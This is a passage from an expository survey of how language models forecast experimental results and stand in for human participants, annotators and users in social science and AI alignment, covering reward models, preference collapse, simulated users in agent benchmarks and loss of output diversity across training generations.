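| 2 that work very well, to everyone's surprise | 6 | 0 |

The forecasts are exactly right for 98 ideas and correlate at 0.87 with the true effects. The laboratory tests the 20 ideas with the highest forecasts, and their average effect is 4 points, compared with 1.5 for ideas chosen at random. But the laboratory never tests the two best ideas, and it has no way of noticing this because all 20 experiments match the forecasts.

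Bansal and colleagues give a formula for the value of such a filter. If forecasts and results follow a normal distribution, the top-ranked idea achieves on average a share r of the best idea's advantage over the average idea, where r is the correlation between forecasts and results. For Claude Opus 5.5, that share is about 70%. For the vaccination ideas, the formula would give 87%, but the true share is (4 − 1.5)/(6 − 1.5), or about 55%. The formula fails here because the forecasting errors are rare and very large instead of small and common.

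The laboratory could use four of its 20 tests on ideas drawn at random from the 80 that the filter rejected. This would lower the average effect of the tested ideas from 4 to about 3.4 points and give a 10% chance of testing at least one of the two surprises. Using those four tests on the ideas with the most uncertain forecasts could be more efficient, but only if the model's stated uncertainty is informative. Stated uncertainty was generally informative in Vivalt's economics trials, but not in SciPredict.

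### The value of a predictable study

Vivalt's results raise the question of what a study is worth when a model could have forecast its result. For a decision-maker, the study's value depends on whether it could change the decision. Suppose a school system will adopt a program if it raises test scores by at least 0.05 SD, and forecasts have a typical error of 0.12 SD. If the forecast is 0.25 SD, the chance that the true effect is below the threshold is only about 5%, so a trial would rarely change the decision. If the forecast is 0.06 SD, the chance is about 47%, and a trial could be well worth its cost.

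Predictable studies are also useful for checking the models' forecasts. Every correlation and correction factor for these models comes from experiments on people. If researchers stopped running the experiments that models seem able to forecast, they would not find out when the forecasts became inaccurate.

In 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned that AI can create "illusions of understanding", in which scientists believe they understand more than they do. Crockett (2026) describes two of these in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*. In an *illusion of objectivity*, researchers treat a model as neutral although it reflects the views of its engineers and of the people represented in its training data. In an *illusion of exploratory breadth*, they mistake the questions that automated tools can address for all the questions worth asking.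 Crockett fears that a narrow set of methods and questions will come to dominate social science, and cites Manning and colleagues' system as an example of proposals to automate the whole research process.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* argues that the main obstacles to simulation, including bias and poor performance in new settings, can be addressed. In Miller's article, Hewitt recommends that researchers simulate a study of climate attitudes or vaccine trust before running it, and use the results to supplement their own intuition. Better models and careful use would reduce the illusion of objectivity, but they might strengthen the illusion of breadth, because researchers are more tempted to study only what can be described in a prompt as models become more accurate on text-based experiments.

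Human researchers have blind spots too, as the economists in the lost-wallet study showed, but automation may give them all the same ones. If ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of testing a surprising idea, there is a 65% chance that at least one will, but only a 10% chance if all ten rely on the same model to choose. Switching some laboratories to another model may not help much, since the two Gemini models in Dooskin's web-page tests usually agreed, even when they were wrong. Crockett recommends open models, tools built for specific tasks, and continued funding for interviews, fieldwork and other qualitative research on parts of social life that are hard to quantify.

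## Simulated people in AI alignment

Developers also use simulated people to decide how language models should behave. *Alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, requires huge numbers of human judgments, such as which of two answers is better, whether a customer service agent was helpful, or what a country's citizens think about a contested question. Language models now supply many of these judgments. Mistakes in them can spread further than a bad forecast in a research project, because a developer may train the next model on them.

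### AI feedback in training

The standard method of preference training is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. The model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

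With *AI feedback*, a language model instead of a person reads a prompt, two answers and instructions about what counts as better, then picks one of the answers. Anthropic used this approach in 2022 to train a model to be harmless, with a list of principles as the instructions.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether simulated annotators could replace human ones in research on training methods. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another (66%). But its choices were too consistent, so the team created 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts and reversed 25% of their choices at random. A thousand judgments cost $6, a fiftieth of the human price. Training methods ranked almost the same whether the team used simulated or human feedback throughout (a correlation of 0.98).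 This supports using simulation to compare methods, which was AlpacaFarm's purpose, but not to train a model for public use.

Simulated annotators can also apply the same instructions to millions of answers, while human labels are noisy. They can spare people from reading large amounts of abuse, threats and graphic violence, which developers need to label when they train a model to handle such material safely.

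### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Most reward models use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assumes that the probability of choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = e<sup>r<sub>A</sub></sup> / (e<sup>r<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>r<sub>B</sub></sup>)

Here r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the scores of A and B. If a share p of annotators choose A, the gap r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub> that fits their choices is ln[p/(1 − p)].

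*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a secular reply and others one that affirms their faith. Suppose 60% of people prefer the secular reply and 40% the religious one. The gap in log-odds is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If simulated annotators split 95 to 5 instead, it is ln(95/5), or about 2.94.

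In the last step of training, the developer maximizes the average score minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The resulting model gives each reply with a probability proportional to

starting probability × e<sup>score/β</sup>

A smaller β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization. If the model starts out giving the two replies equally often, it ends up giving the religious reply this often:

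| β | Trained on people's choices (60 to 40) | Trained on simulated choices (95 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | practically never |

At β = 0.5, a reply that 40% of people prefer appears about three times in a thousand. The last row shows that strong optimization nearly eliminates it even when the labels are accurate. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this *preference collapse* and point out that the starting model also passes on its own bias. If the starting model gave the secular reply 80% of the time, accurate labels and a β of 1 would raise that share to 86%.

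Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, designed to make the model reproduce the reward model's split. In tests on two small models, it reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. But it can't correct for bad annotators, because it would reproduce a false split of 95 to 5 as closely as a true one of 60 to 40.

Adding random noise doesn't solve the problem either. Reversing a quarter of the simulated choices, as in AlpacaFarm, would turn a 95 to 5 split into 72.5 to 27.5, which is closer to the human split. But it would also turn a unanimous verdict on a plainly wrong answer into 75 to 25. Real people disagree much more about some questions than others, and uniform noise can't reproduce that.

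### Simulated annotators compared with people

Researchers usually test a simulated annotator by measuring how often it agrees with people, and models often do well. On 300 pairs of answers in *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, and with models about as often or more. But the models agreed with one another over 90% of the time, so a panel of models would agree more often than a panel of people.

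*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether a model recognizes a question that divides people. It used two datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of answers. Preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request, so they were not simply mistakes.

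A language model acting as judge could declare a tie, but in the first dataset it picked a winner about as often for pairs on which people disagreed (73.8%) as for pairs on which they agreed (73.1%). In the second, it picked a winner somewhat less often when people disagreed (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%). The gap between standard reward models' scores identified the pairs on which people disagreed slightly less well than chance, even when the team trained the models on every annotator's choice instead of the majority's.

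When people disagreed about whether a model should have refused a request, the judge chose the answer that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A developer who relied on such a judge could unintentionally make a model less cautious.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human judgments on each item, 31,250 in total. Scores from reward models and language-model judges tracked average human ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality or divided the annotators. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because similar options leave little variation to predict, as in the megastudies, and a second panel of people would also have done worse. Comparing one half of the annotators with the other half on the same answers would show how much of the drop is due to the models.

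Some results are more favorable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that when models labeled texts, they disagreed with people and with one another mostly on texts that people also disagreed about. Disagreement among several models might therefore identify contested questions even if a single model's choice does not. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's ratings of computer code had an overall spread close to that of experts' ratings on every quality except commenting.

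Newer judges may also be better. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which Dooskin used for A/B tests. GPT-5.4 reached 0.48 with the human majority and GPT-5.5 reached 0.59, compared with 0.72 between pairs of human experts. The true gap between GPT-5.5 and the experts is probably larger than 0.13, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's and should be easier to match.

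Small differences in taste can change which system looks best. In *DSArena* (2026), people and model judges evaluated the same 500 pairs of reports by data-analysis agents, which are AI systems that use software tools. People put more weight on speed and figures, while the judges more often favored agents that used more tools and produced more files. The two groups' rankings of the agents were only weakly to moderately correlated. Optimizing an agent for those judges could make it slower and lead it to use more tools and produce more files than users want.

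### Simulated users in evaluations

Developers also need to know how an agent behaves over a whole conversation. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, a language model plays the customer. It receives instructions such as which order to return and what to accept instead. The agent receives the company's rules and access to its database. When their conversation ends, a program checks whether the database is in the required state.

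In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users facing the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

Most simulated users were too easy to help because they provided details early, stayed polite and seldom complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. On a realism index from 0 to 100, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. A safety test with such users could easily miss failures that occur only when someone is vague, impatient or angry.

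Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied 18 of the retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among Americans, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Averaged across six levels of task difficulty, the gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

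Part of each gap would exist even with a perfect simulation, because the team sorted tasks by their results in only five simulated runs. A task that fails all five partly by bad luck will tend to do better next time. This doesn't explain the difference between the dialects, since both groups did the same tasks. A single simulated success rate can't be right for both groups when the agent serves them unequally, and a developer who saw only that rate would not learn about the inequality.

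*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging results. Its dataset contains 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine models on a math problem or a document. Ratings from simulated users with detailed profiles correlated with human ratings at 0.77 for math and 0.70 for documents, at less than 3% of the cost. Without the profiles, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.55. However, GPT-4o had extracted each profile from the conversation that the simulation was supposed to match, so the simulated users were based on more information than a developer would have about new users.

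These results are compatible with Zhou's. If simulated users raise every agent's success rate by 10 points, developers can still tell which agent is best, but not whether it is good enough to release.

Training on real users' messages has had mixed success. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced UserLM-8b, a model trained to write as a user, and found it more realistic than an ordinary assistant told to play a user. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also found that UserLM-8b generally came closer to real behavior. But in Zhou's customer service tasks, the model scored only 62.0 for realism and sometimes introduced itself as the service agent. Imitating how people write evidently isn't enough when the simulated user must also follow a detailed role.

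### Personas as a stand-in for a population

Simulated people can also represent a population's values. A developer has a silicon sample answer questions about values or compare replies, then uses the totals as a training target or as a standard for judging another model.

OpinionQA, created by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues in 2023, was an early test of how well models reflect public opinion. It compares models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans, overall and within demographic groups. According to Xiao and colleagues, models often assigned more than 99% probability to the dominant opinion. Such a model would be a poor source of information about minorities, however carefully a developer weighted its answers.

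Detailed profiles may do little to make simulated people more accurate. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), simulated design preferences differed from people's in 46% of tasks, and generic personas did about as well as those with demographic and personality details. Simulated respondents also tend to exaggerate differences between political parties, so a developer who used them to look for a reply acceptable to both sides might wrongly conclude that none exists.

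Even a panel of real people can give misleading results if a model writes all the options. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferred replies with those of 21 models. In English, the models consistently leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of people's scores fell in that range. When a typical model wrote four replies to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, so people who wanted such a reply usually could not choose one.

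### When a model's preferences train the next model

These problems could reinforce one another. Preference training makes a model's answers more alike. If that model then generates and evaluates the answers used to train its successor, the successor's answers could be even less varied from the start.

Suppose each new model starts from the previous one and β is 1. In one version, people choose between the secular and religious replies in every round, and 40% of them always prefer the religious one. In the other, people choose only in the first round. In later rounds, the previous model chooses instead, picking each reply as often as it would give that reply itself.

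| Round | Religious replies, people choose | Religious replies, previous model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 23% | 16% |
| 4 | 16% | 4% |
| 5 | 12% | 0.2% |

The religious reply becomes rarer whether people or the model supply the preferences, because each round builds on the last, but it disappears much faster when the model supplies them. If developers started each round from the original model and used people's choices, the religious reply would stay at 40%.

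In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured parts of this process by following Olmo 3, a family of open models, through each stage of training. In the version for ordinary instructions, differences in meaning between answers to the same prompt fell to 34% of their original level. The first stage, which used example answers from several models, removed 38 percentage points. Preference training, which used data that included pairs judged by GPT models, removed another 23. A version that learned from the reasoning of only two other models lost 62 points in the first stage.

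Preference training is therefore not the only cause of the narrowing, and training data also matters a great deal. Some of the narrowing was desirable because it removed wrong answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can also be too varied rather than too narrow, depending on the model and the data.

Researchers disagree about how similar different models have become. Jiang and colleagues reported that models often give nearly the same answer to open-ended questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that many answers with different ideas also count as similar under the original test because they respond to the same prompt. After allowing for this, they still found some excess similarity, but they had no human answers for comparison.

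The evidence on repeated rounds comes from two related experiments, neither of which used language models' preferences. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), groups of models trained on their own output for ten rounds, and having a diverse group helped more as the rounds increased. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) trained image models repeatedly on a mixture of real images and selected outputs, and in one case the images gradually shifted toward warm colors.

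People might also become part of the loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports early evidence that the variety of ideas in users' messages about values fell faster after chatbot updates, though new versions may also attract different users or uses, which could explain the change.

The full loop is therefore an inference from these separate findings. A direct test would train two series of models over several generations, one using people's choices and the other using the previous model's choices, and track how often the models still give the answer a known minority prefers.

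### What people choose and what is good for them

Even a perfect simulation of annotators would predict only which answers they choose, not whether they would endorse those choices on reflection or whether the answers are good for them.

Suppose users ask about investing their savings in a friend's restaurant, and they choose between a reply that praises the idea and one that warns that the restaurant loses money. At first, 60% choose the praise. After a week with the restaurant's accounts, only 25% would still choose it. Whether they are better off depends on what happens to their money and perhaps to the friendship. An accurate forecast of the 60% can't be used to infer what users would choose after seeing the accounts, or whether they would be better off, unless someone has studied how these are related.

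Choice, endorsement and welfare each need different evidence. A single comparison is enough to measure a choice. Measuring endorsement means asking people again after they have had time, better information or a discussion with someone who disagrees. Studying welfare requires following what happens to people and having a view of what makes a life go well, which no set of preferences can settle.

User satisfaction can differ from other standards of success even in a simple task. Zhou and colleagues found that people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Either standard can be wrong, since the check can reject an acceptable solution and a customer can be pleased with a refund that the rules forbid.

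A reasonable argument for relying on people's choices anyway is that choices can be observed, whereas a developer who claims to know what people would want on reflection may be substituting their own views. Simulated reflection has this problem too. A model can easily write what a thoughtful version of someone would conclude, but we don't know how accurate that is until real people have gone through the same process.

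### Keeping disagreement in the data

One proposal is to train models to predict the distribution of people's judgments instead of choosing a single winner. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built reward models that estimate both an answer's average score and how much people differ about it. These models predicted choices as well as standard reward models and were better at identifying pairs of answers that people disagreed about, though they scored only 0.58 to 0.65 on that task, where 0.5 is chance. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) similarly trains automated judges to predict the full distribution of human verdicts.

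*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) takes the opposite approach, treating disagreement as noise and inferring one correct label by estimating which annotators are reliable. This makes sense for a question about arithmetic, but for the two replies about grief it would remove a real difference between people. Asking annotators the same question twice would help distinguish carelessness from real disagreement, because careless answers are more likely to change than settled preferences.

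Another approach is to recruit more varied people and offer them more varied answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues released 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries. They had a model write four answers together, each representing different values, instead of generating each answer separately. In tests, this raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Annotators explained 44% of their choices, which could help developers understand why people disagree.

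Developers can also fit a separate reward model to each group of annotators. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this approach in a survey of ways to combine conflicting preferences. More accurate predictions can inform how the models are used, but someone must still decide how much weight each group gets and whether a chatbot should give different people different answers or give everyone a compromise.

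Human audits are useful whichever method a developer chooses. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators when different people have labeled different items. High overall agreement can hide poor agreement on contested questions. If 10% of questions are contested, a judge that matches the human majority on only half of them but on all the other questions still has 95% overall agreement. An audit should therefore include extra contested questions and report agreement on them separately.
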